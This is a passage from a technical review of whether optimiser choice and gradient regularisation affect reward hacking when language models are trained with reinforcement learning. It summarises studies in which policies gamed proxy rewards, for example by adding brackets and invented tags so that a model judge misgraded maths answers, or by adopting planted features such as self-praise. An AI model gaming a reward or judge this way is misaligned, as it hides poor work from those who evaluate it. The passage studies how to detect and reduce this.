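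*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* compares how AdamW and Muon change Qwen3-1.7B's weight matrices during GRPO on mathematics. The total change, measured as the root of the sum of squares, was 3.7 times as large with Muon. Yet the largest singular value of the change, which limits its effect on any single input, was about 40% smaller. Muon spread its changes over hundreds of directions, while AdamW concentrated them in a few. At equal learning rates, AdamW also produced more KL divergence from the starting policy. These measurements suggest that a given amount of movement in the weights changes the policy's behaviour less under Muon. The best learning rate for Muon was two to four times as high as for AdamW.

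At the learning rates used, Muon moved the policy further from its starting point than AdamW did, both in the GRPO runs on ALFWorld and with the two Qwen3 models on mathematics. This makes it hard to conclude anything about reward hacking from these runs, because if Muon's policy had hacked its reward more, the extra KL divergence alone might have explained it.

An experiment in WebShop, a simulated online shop, allows a crude check for reward hacking. The agent can earn partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the buyer's requirements. If we treat this partial score as a proxy for completing the task exactly, hacking would appear as a rising score with stagnant or falling completion. With AdamW, the score late in training was 0.197 and the completion rate was 0.8%. With Muon, they were 0.554 and 16.8% at the lower learning rate, and 0.854 and 68.9% at the higher one. The two measures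 rose together, so the experiment showed no sign of hacking with the stronger optimiser. However, the score is a fairly faithful measure of the task, and a learned reward model has more errors for a policy to exploit.

### Switching optimisers after pretraining

Most public models are pretrained with Adam or AdamW, so a team that trains a policy with Muon is usually switching to a different optimiser. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that this switch can lower scores after supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on mathematics problems, searched over learning rates for both optimisers, and ran three seeds. The model scored 61.7% on grade-school mathematics with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. On common-sense questions, the two optimisers gave equal scores.

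Qu and colleagues also pretrained two small language models, one with each optimiser, and fine-tuned each with both. Switching optimisers lowered the best learning rate, and even at that rate the model predicted the new text less well than if the optimiser had stayed the same. They thought this suggested that mismatched updates damage what the model already knows. If so, limiting the updates should reduce the damage. LoRA limits them by freezing the original weights, and with LoRA both optimisers scored 59.6% on the mathematics test. The gap closed, but about half of the change came from Adam scoring lower with LoRA than without it.

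*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* reports a result that is hard to reconcile with this. It also fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, but on a broad mixture of instructions. Muon scored 52.3% on the same grade-school test, compared with 50.4% for AdamW, and averaged about three points higher across six benchmarks. Both teams tuned their learning rates, so poor tuning is not an obvious explanation. The clearest difference is that the broad mixture taught many skills at once, while the other team's data taught a narrow one. The variety may have refreshed knowledge that the updates would otherwise have damaged.

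The second team did find that switching from AdamW to Muon increases forgetting. When a 1.2-billion-parameter model pretrained with AdamW was instruction-tuned at a single learning rate, its loss on the original pretraining text rose by 0.49 with AdamW and by 0.73 with Muon. For a model pretrained with Muon, the loss rose by 0.36 with AdamW and by 0.38 with Muon. The extra forgetting did not lower the final benchmark scores.

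Reinforcement learning seems to do less damage than either kind of supervised fine-tuning. The same team ran GRPO on mathematics with three seeds and a tuned learning rate for each optimiser, starting from models pretrained both ways. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Starting model | Before | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B, pretrained with AdamW | 4.2 | 7.6 ± 0.5 | 8.0 ± 1.1 |
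| 1.2B, pretrained with Muon | 8.4 | 11.3 ± 0.8 | 11.3 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.2 | 77.8 ± 1.6 | 78.2 ± 0.6 |

Neither optimiser had a clear advantage, whatever the model's history. Loss on pretraining text rose by at most 0.04. KL divergence was a more useful sign of forgetting than the size of the weight changes. In all four settings, the optimiser that produced less KL divergence also kept a better average score on six unrelated benchmarks. These differences were mostly within the variation between seeds, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

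Recommendation systems provide a smaller piece of evidence. In *MuonRec*, Shan, Cai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter recommender and then applied GRPO, trying Adam and Muon at each stage. Switching from Adam to Muon for reinforcement learning gave slightly lower ranking scores than using Adam throughout (0.1045 compared with 0.1048 on one data set, and 0.1176 compared with 0.1192 on another). Using Muon for both stages gave higher scores, 0.1092 and 0.1231. They suggest that reinforcement learning has too few steps for the weights to adapt to a new optimiser, but did not test this.

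Forgetting matters for research on reward hacking because the two can look alike. Suppose a policy trained with Muon gets higher scores from the reward model but answers factual questions less accurately. It may have learned to guess confidently because the reward model scores confident guesses highly, or it may have forgotten some facts while improving its answers in legitimate ways. An experimenter could separate these explanations by training a second policy with the same optimiser, to the same KL divergence, on a reward that comes from checking answers automatically. If the second policy also became less accurate on factual questions, the reward model's errors would not be needed to explain the loss.

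### What a fair comparison must match

Testing whether the policy's optimiser affects reward hacking requires searching over learning rates for every optimiser, across a range wide enough that results get worse at both ends. Neither the ALFWorld study nor Mukherjee and colleagues report such a search for AdamW. The answer also depends on how the experimenter chooses among the rates. Picking the rate with the highest proxy reward may select the run that exploits the reward model most, while picking the one with the best true performance may discard the runs in which hacking occurred. Publishing the proxy and true rewards for every rate would avoid this choice.

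A fair comparison of optimisers needs more than an equal number of steps, because optimisers move the policy at different speeds. For example, true performance might start to fall once the KL divergence passes 10 with either optimiser, but one might reach that point after 150 steps and the other after 300. At step 200, only the first policy would be hacking its reward. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop would remove this difference, so it is weak evidence about the optimisers. Plotting true performance against KL divergence would show that both policies follow the same curve.

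Two policies at the same KL divergence can have changed in different ways. For example, one may have become wordier and the other more accurate. The illustration with steady and noisy gradients predicts such a difference, and an experimenter could look for it by comparing length, confidence and correctness at several matched values of KL divergence. The experiment would need repeated runs, because success rates on ALFWorld varied so much between seeds.

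The starting models should include at least one pretrained with each optimiser, as in the GRPO experiments on mathematics. If Muon led to more hacking only in models pretrained with AdamW, the cause would be the change of optimiser between pretraining and reinforcement learning rather than Muon itself. Every run also has to use the same reward model, with its scores on the same scale.

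## Sharp reward maxima, gradient regularisation and reward hacking

The experiments comparing SGD, AdamW and Muon on automatically checked tasks did not measure reward hacking. The most direct evidence that changing the update rule can affect hacking comes from policies still trained with Adam, but on gradients modified to steer them away from sharp peaks in the reward. Judging that evidence requires a way to tell when hacking begins.

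### The over-optimisation curve

Collecting human judgements at every stage of training would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these. They then used PPO to train policies against the smaller models, whose scores were the proxy reward, and treated the gold model's score as the true objective.

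As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. If the formula holds that far, a policy has lost everything it gained by the time its KL divergence is about 7.4 times the value at the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model.

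Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to errors that grow outside the training data, because random error in the proxy can't explain it. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, half of any rise in the proxy would be a rise in the gold score, which would never start to fall. They give the example of a reward model that learns from answers of moderate length that longer is better, and so also favours very long ones. On this reading, noise lowers $a$, while reliance on a spurious feature raises $b$ and makes the gold score peak earlier. An optimiser that changed how much a reward model relied on length should therefore change where the gold score peaks.

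Policies trained with different KL penalties had the same gold score at the same KL divergence, so the penalty worked like early stopping, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because a policy can drift in ways that change neither the gold score nor the proxy score. For a comparison of SGD with Muon, it would be safer to plot the gold score against the proxy score as well.

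### Best-of-n as a control

In best-of-n sampling, the starting policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Since nobody updates the policy, it has no optimiser, no learning rate and no step size. Only the ranking matters, so the scale of the scores has no effect either. The KL divergence follows from $n$ alone,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

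which gives 5.9 for 1,000 responses. If an experimenter trained one reward model with SGD and another with Adam, then let both choose from the same 1,000 responses to each prompt, any difference in the gold score would come from the reward models. Several runs with each optimiser would show whether it exceeded the variation between seeds.

In one of Gao and colleagues' examples of such a selection, the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. A small proxy reward model picked "A sponge" from the first ten samples. From 100 samples, it picked a reply about a tornado full of sharp debris, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 samples, it picked a reply about potholes, which the gold model rated above "A sponge". The gold model also makes mistakes, and these experiments can't detect any that the proxy shares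 with it.

Best-of-n also finds only the reward model's errors on responses that the starting policy already writes. Even 60,000 samples bring the KL divergence from that policy to about 10, and reinforcement learning can go much further. A reward model that passes a best-of-n test could therefore still fail when a policy is trained against it. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, but reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

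Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used best-of-n to measure the benefit of more preference data. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, all with AdamW, and recorded the highest gold score each model reached with up to 8,192 responses. This peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, although $\log M$ fitted the smallest reward models almost as well. On the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve, doubling the largest data set would raise the peak by about a tenth as much as going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, so an optimiser that raised it by the same amount would help as much as doubling the data.

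They also prove an upper limit on the gain that holds for any method of fitting the reward model. The optimiser could still matter a lot, because their proof assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent, which means a comparison carries no information about responses outside it. Implicit bias concerns those responses, so the theorem doesn't account for it.

### From flat maxima to accurate rewards

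*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that many of a reward model's errors are narrow peaks, where a small change to a response, such as odd formatting, sharply raises the score without improving the response. If so, training that avoids sharp maxima should also avoid many of these errors. The argument goes from the policy's parameters to its outputs, and then to the reward model's loss.

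They call a maximum flat if moving the parameters a limited distance in any direction lowers the expected proxy reward by at most a small amount $\hat L$. To connect parameters with outputs, they assume that a response is a point in continuous space, which the policy draws from a Gaussian distribution with fixed spread. A small change in the parameters then shifts the centre of the distribution. If the maximum is flat, shifting the centre by up to some distance $D$ also costs at most $\hat L$. Provided that the slope of the proxy reward changes at a rate of at most $\kappa$, the slope at the centre is at most

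$$G = \frac{\hat L}{D} + \frac{\kappa D}{2} + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|,$$

where $Z$ is the policy's random noise.

Two responses form a sharp pair if they are at most $\delta$ apart but their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. The limit on the slope rules out sharp pairs within distance $r=(K/\delta-G)/\kappa$ of the centre, so the probability $P$ of drawing one is at most $2\Pr(\|Z\|>r)$. In a one-dimensional example with $\kappa=1$, $D=0.5$, noise of standard deviation 0.5, $K=2$ and $\delta=1$, reducing $\hat L$ from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers this upper bound on $P$ from 97% to 4%.

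The last step assumes that the true reward changes gradually, by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The true rewards of two responses in a sharp pair then differ by at most $L\delta$, so a rater prefers the better one with probability at most $\sigma(L\delta)$. The reward model, however, predicts a preference with probability above $\sigma(K)$. A standard inequality turns the gap between these probabilities into extra Bradley-Terry loss, compared with the loss of the true reward:

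$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; 2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P.$$

With $K=2$ and $L\delta=0.5$, the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.622. If a tenth of all pairs are sharp, the excess loss is at least $2\times0.258^2\times0.1$, or about 0.013. This is small compared with the loss of 0.69 that a reward model gets by guessing, but the actual excess could be larger.

### Adding a gradient penalty to Adam

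Gradient regularisation penalises the size of the gradient. Let $\mathcal L$ be the training loss, here the negative of the expected reward, and let $g$ be its gradient. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal L + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|g\|^2.$$

The gradient is zero at an exact maximum of the reward, however sharp, so the penalty vanishes there. But training never sits exactly at the maximum. At a distance $x$ from a maximum with curvature $h$, the gradient is $hx$ and the penalty is $\gamma h^2x^2/2$, so ten times the curvature gives a hundred times the penalty at the same distance.

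The gradient of the penalty is $\gamma Hg$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. That matrix is far too large to compute, so the method estimates its product with $g$ from two ordinary gradients:

1. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the program computes $g$.
2. The program temporarily moves the parameters to $\theta+\nu g$, with $\nu=0.001$.
3. It computes a second gradient $g'$ there, from the same responses and scores.
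4. It restores the parameters and passes $g+\gamma(g'-g)/\nu$ to Adam.

In one set of runs, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase given that generating the responses takes over seven seconds. The method adds a term to the objective and leaves Adam unchanged, but it still affects how the parameters respond to a given reward. Since the proxy reward stays the same, comparing runs with and without the method tests whether the policy's update rule can affect reward hacking.

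### Results with reward models and model judges

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 policies on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, using GRPO and a reward model fitted to GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. GPT-4.1 Nano then compared each policy's answers with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
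| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Gradient regularisation's advantage over a KL penalty is largest at 3 billion parameters, at 6 points, but that result comes from one run of each method. At 1.5 billion, the researchers repeated the whole pipeline three times, including the reward model, and gradient regularisation won each time by 1.6 to 3.2 points. The KL penalty's win rate varied from 25.1% to 38.5% across those repetitions, so the 6-point lead could be partly due to chance. Gradient regularisation also ran at a higher learning rate, $5\times10^{-6}$ compared with $3\times10^{-6}$. The researchers tuned the rate for each method, but $5\times10^{-6}$ was the highest rate in the main search.

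Hacking was easier to see when a language model judged answers to maths problems. The policies answered grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored each answer after seeing the correct one. The table compares this judge with a rule that checked answers automatically. Figures are percentages of test problems solved, and those for the smaller policy include the standard deviation over three seeds.

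| Training | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 52.1 ± 0.3 | 72.9 | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 ± 1.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 ± 1.7 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 ± 1.0 | 75.7 | 41.0 ± 2.8 | 67.8 |

Without regularisation, the larger policy ended up far worse than it began. With the smaller policy, the judge's score rose steeply while accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to add unnecessary brackets and invented tags that caused the judge to misgrade its answers. The gradient norm rose at the same time. With gradient regularisation, accuracy kept improving.

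The gap between 55.5% and 67.8% is a less certain measure of the method's advantage over a KL penalty, because the researchers carried over the KL penalty's strength from earlier experiments without tuning it for this task. They did not tune the gradient penalty's strength for this task either. The gap between the method and the unregularised runs is much larger and harder to dismiss.

The rule-based reward also gave points for following a format. Unregularised policies followed the format slightly more faithfully but solved fewer problems, which Ackermann and colleagues count as reward hacking. They also count a result on MATH, a harder set of problems, where accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000 without regularisation but rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. These changes are small, and the fall may be due to forgetting or overfitting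 rather than reward hacking.

The researchers also tested the claimed mechanism by training a small policy to summarise Reddit posts and having a gold reward model label pairs of its responses. The stronger the gradient penalty, the lower the proxy reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on these pairs. With a strong penalty, the loss fell below its value at the start of training, which did not happen with a KL penalty. This supports the idea that the gradient penalty leads policies to responses that the reward model scores more accurately. However, the loss would also fall if the two responses in each pair began to differ more in quality, making them easier to rank.

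### Resetting the reference model

The summarisation task also provides evidence that the path of training matters. A KL penalty normally measures the distance from the starting policy $\pi_0$ throughout. With reference resets, the current policy replaces the reference at regular intervals, here every 200 steps. If each round of training reached its optimum, the policy after $k$ rounds would be

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(k\,r(x,y)/\lambda\big).$$

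A single run with the weaker penalty $\lambda/k$ has the same optimum as $k$ rounds with penalty $\lambda$. For example, five rounds with $\lambda=0.3$ are equivalent, in the limit, to one long run with $\lambda=0.06$.

After about 1,200 steps, the two procedures had reached similar proxy rewards, but the policy with resets had a much higher gold score. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and that of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 54.1% to 70.2%. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not improve (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them). Gradually weakening the penalty to match the resets round by round helped less than the resets did.

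Ackermann and colleagues explain this by implicit gradient regularisation. In each round, the gradient norm jumped after the reset and fell once the reward had levelled off. The reward model's loss and the sharpness of the maximum fell with it. They measured sharpness as the largest drop in reward over 32 random changes to the parameters. However, all of these quantities could simply depend on the time since the last reset. Ackermann and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that each new reference keeps the policy near a good region it has already found. Under either explanation, two procedures with the same theoretical optimum and similar proxy rewards produced policies of different quality.

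### What the flatness argument leaves out

Language models output sequences of tokens, not Gaussian points in a continuous space. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between responses by the network's hidden states, so that responses with similar meanings are close. Even then, the true reward may change abruptly between nearby responses. The answers 42 and 43 are close by almost any measure, but if only one solves the problem, a correct reward model would have to change sharply between them.

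The argument also does not show that flatness limits the excess loss. Flatness puts an upper limit on the probability of sharp pairs, but sharp pairs put only a lower limit on the excess loss, so the loss can be high even when sharp pairs are rare. Suppose a reward model gives one point for every hundred words. Two responses that differ by ten words differ by only 0.1 in reward, so no two similar responses form a sharp pair, but a policy can still raise its score by padding. The argument might therefore not cover length, the best-known spurious feature. The researchers acknowledge that gradient regularisation could favour a flat maximum that is wrong, and that the gradient norm would then give false reassurance, but they did not encounter such a case.

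The practical method also departs from the theory in step 3, which reuses the original responses. In theory, new responses should be sampled, because the moved parameters define a slightly different policy. When the researchers did this with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, its best win rate fell from 58.4% to 53.0%, in single runs. New responses add noise, which may explain the drop. Both figures are below the 78.1% that the same model reached with reference resets, though the training settings may have differed.

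Adam complicates the explanation further. Suppose the curvature matrix $H$ is diagonal and constant, so that each parameter has its own curvature $h_i$. The penalty then multiplies each entry of the gradient by $1+\gamma h_i$. Adam divides each entry by its running size, so this factor cancels and the penalty doesn't change the steps. Under Adam, the penalty can therefore have an effect only if the curvature changes or the parameters interact. For example, if the gradient is $(1,-0.1)$, every entry of $H$ is 1 and $\gamma=1$, the penalty changes the gradient to $(1.9, 0.8)$, which reverses the direction in which Adam moves the second parameter. A penalty of the same strength could have a different effect under SGD, which doesn't rescale each entry separately.

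Nobody has made that comparison. Ackermann and colleagues trained all their policies with Adam and their reward models with AdamW. Their experiments show that changing how a policy responds to a fixed reward can change reward hacking, but they don't show that replacing Adam with SGD or Muon would do so.

### Does SGD or Adam penalise the gradient anyway?

An optimiser takes steps of finite size, and these can have the same effect as a penalty. Barrett and Dherin showed in 2021 that gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ closely follows the smooth path of steepest descent for a modified loss,

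$$\mathcal L + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2.$$

For the loss $x^2/2$ with $\eta=0.1$, one step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by 0.9. Over the same time, the smooth path for the original loss multiplies $x$ by 0.9048, and the path for the modified loss multiplies it by 0.9003, which is closer to the actual step. When each step uses a small batch, the penalty applies to each batch's gradient, so it discourages noisy regions as well as steep ones.

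This penalty has the same form as the explicit one, with $\gamma=\eta/2$. Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for SGD in their reinforcement learning runs, which corresponds to $\gamma=0.05$, within the range of 0.001 to 0.1 that Ackermann and colleagues searched. SGD might therefore already regularise gradients about as much as Ackermann and colleagues' explicit penalty, which would be a reason to expect less reward hacking with SGD. The comparison is rough because the effect of a given $\gamma$ depends on the scale of the rewards and on how the program averages over tokens.

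Adam's steps have a different effect. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derived the corresponding correction for Adam with full batches. Let $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ be the settings that determine how long Adam's averages of gradients and of squared gradients last. When the stability constant is negligible, Adam behaves like sign descent on

$$\mathcal L + \frac{\eta}{2}\left(\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}-\frac{1+\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}\right)\|\nabla\mathcal L\|_1.$$

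With the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999, the bracket is $19-1999=-1980$. The penalty is negative, so Adam resists reducing the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm. This happens because Adam's divisor adjusts slowly, so Adam slows down as the policy enters a flatter region and speeds up as it enters a steeper one.

The sign of the penalty depends on the settings:

- If $\beta_1$ is larger than $\beta_2$, which is unusual, Adam penalises the $\ell_1$ norm. If they are equal, the two terms cancel.
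- With 0.9 and 0.95, the bracket is −20, so the effect is 99 times weaker than with the default values.
- If the stability constant is large compared with the gradients, Adam penalises the squared $\ell_2$ norm, as gradient descent with momentum does.

Cattaneo and colleagues add the constant $\varepsilon$ inside the square root. With the default memory settings, their formula changes sign only when a gradient falls below about a tenth of $\sqrt\varepsilon$. In PyTorch's version, with the default constant, the sign changes at a gradient of about $10^{-10}$. Most of the divisors that Mukherjee and colleagues measured during reinforcement learning were at least a thousand times larger than that, so the penalty should be negative for a policy trained with Adam.

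In experiments with image classifiers trained on full batches, the settings with the strongest predicted effect also generalised worst. But the theory assumes a fixed loss and no gradient noise. In reinforcement learning, the training data changes as the policy changes, and noise may make up most of each gradient. If so, the term Adam divides by mainly reflects the noise and may not track the steepness of the loss.

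Noise can reverse the conclusion. In *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) proved that once Adam has nearly minimised the loss and noise makes it drift among many equally good solutions, it moves towards flatter ones. The kind of flatness differs from SGD's. When the noise comes from random label errors, SGD reduces the sum of the curvatures along the individual parameters, while Adam reduces the sum of their square roots.

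For example, suppose one solution has curvatures 100 and 0, and another has 36 and 36. SGD favours the second because its curvatures have a smaller sum (72 rather than 100). Adam favours the first because the square roots of its curvatures have a smaller sum (10 rather than 12). Adam therefore tolerates one very sharp direction if the others are flat. This helped it recover sparse solutions from less data in one kind of model, but not in matrix factorisation. The matrix factorisation result agrees with Singh's finding that Adam recovered low-rank matrices poorly.

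The two results about Adam are compatible because they apply to different stages of training. The drift that Li and colleagues describe takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps, or about $10^{11}$ at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, ignoring constant factors. The AlpacaFarm policies trained for at most 1,000 steps. A policy whose reward is still rising is also not yet near a set of equally good solutions. In runs of this length, Adam probably provides little useful regularisation and may slightly oppose it. Lowering $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to 0.95 would be a simple test, although it would also change how Adam responds to noise.

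### Planted biases under a fixed training method

The errors of a learned reward model are hard to list in advance, so it is difficult to say which of them a policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known errors in the reward. A large language model scored each response against a written rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 whenever the response had a chosen feature. The feature was a set of specific words, a rigid format, a phrase of blessing, or praise for the response itself. The rubric score, without the bonus, served as the true objective.

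They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with GRPO on two data sets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Hacking occurred in six of the eight combinations. They counted it as starting at the step when the bonus had clearly separated the two rewards and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

| Data set | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
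|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing | – | None seen |
| HealthBench | Blessing | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| HealthBench | Format | – | None seen |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and in poor responses during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means it was equally common in both. With a ratio of 0.53, a feature that appeared in 10% of poor responses appeared in about 5.6% of good ones. Within each data set, the lower the ratio, the later hacking began. There were only six runs, but the order also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

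The earlier formula for a policy with two possible responses suggests why. Suppose a share $p$ of responses have the feature, and having it costs $c$ points of the true score on average. The pressure on the log-odds of producing the feature is then

$$p(1-p)(0.5-c).$$

A low odds ratio suggests a high cost $c$, which leaves a smaller net gain from the bonus. The formula also depends on how common the feature is initially, which the odds ratio doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature's rarity explains why two of the combinations showed no hacking.

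Once hacking had begun, the feature usually spread quickly. The exception was the format bias on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whatever the size of the bonus. This format was also harder to produce. When asked for it directly, the untrained policy succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The researchers conclude that the difficulty of producing a feature limits how fast it spreads. However, GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses, which would also make the speed less sensitive to the size of the bonus.

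Hacking could also make the policy worse at the task it was trained on. After training on HealthBench with the self-praise bonus, the policy scored 36.1 on that benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before training.

Planted biases fix the reward model's errors, so an experimenter could use them to compare policy optimisers, whereas best-of-n sampling removes the policy's optimiser to isolate the effect of those errors. Wang and colleagues instead varied the bias under the same training method, and found that the policy exploited some errors hundreds of steps before others. The optimiser may change these delays, because rarity slowed SGD far more than sign descent in the earlier calculation for a rare response. Replacing SGD with Adam should therefore make the policy exploit rare features sooner, with a smaller effect on common ones, provided that the rare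 features appear in most batches.
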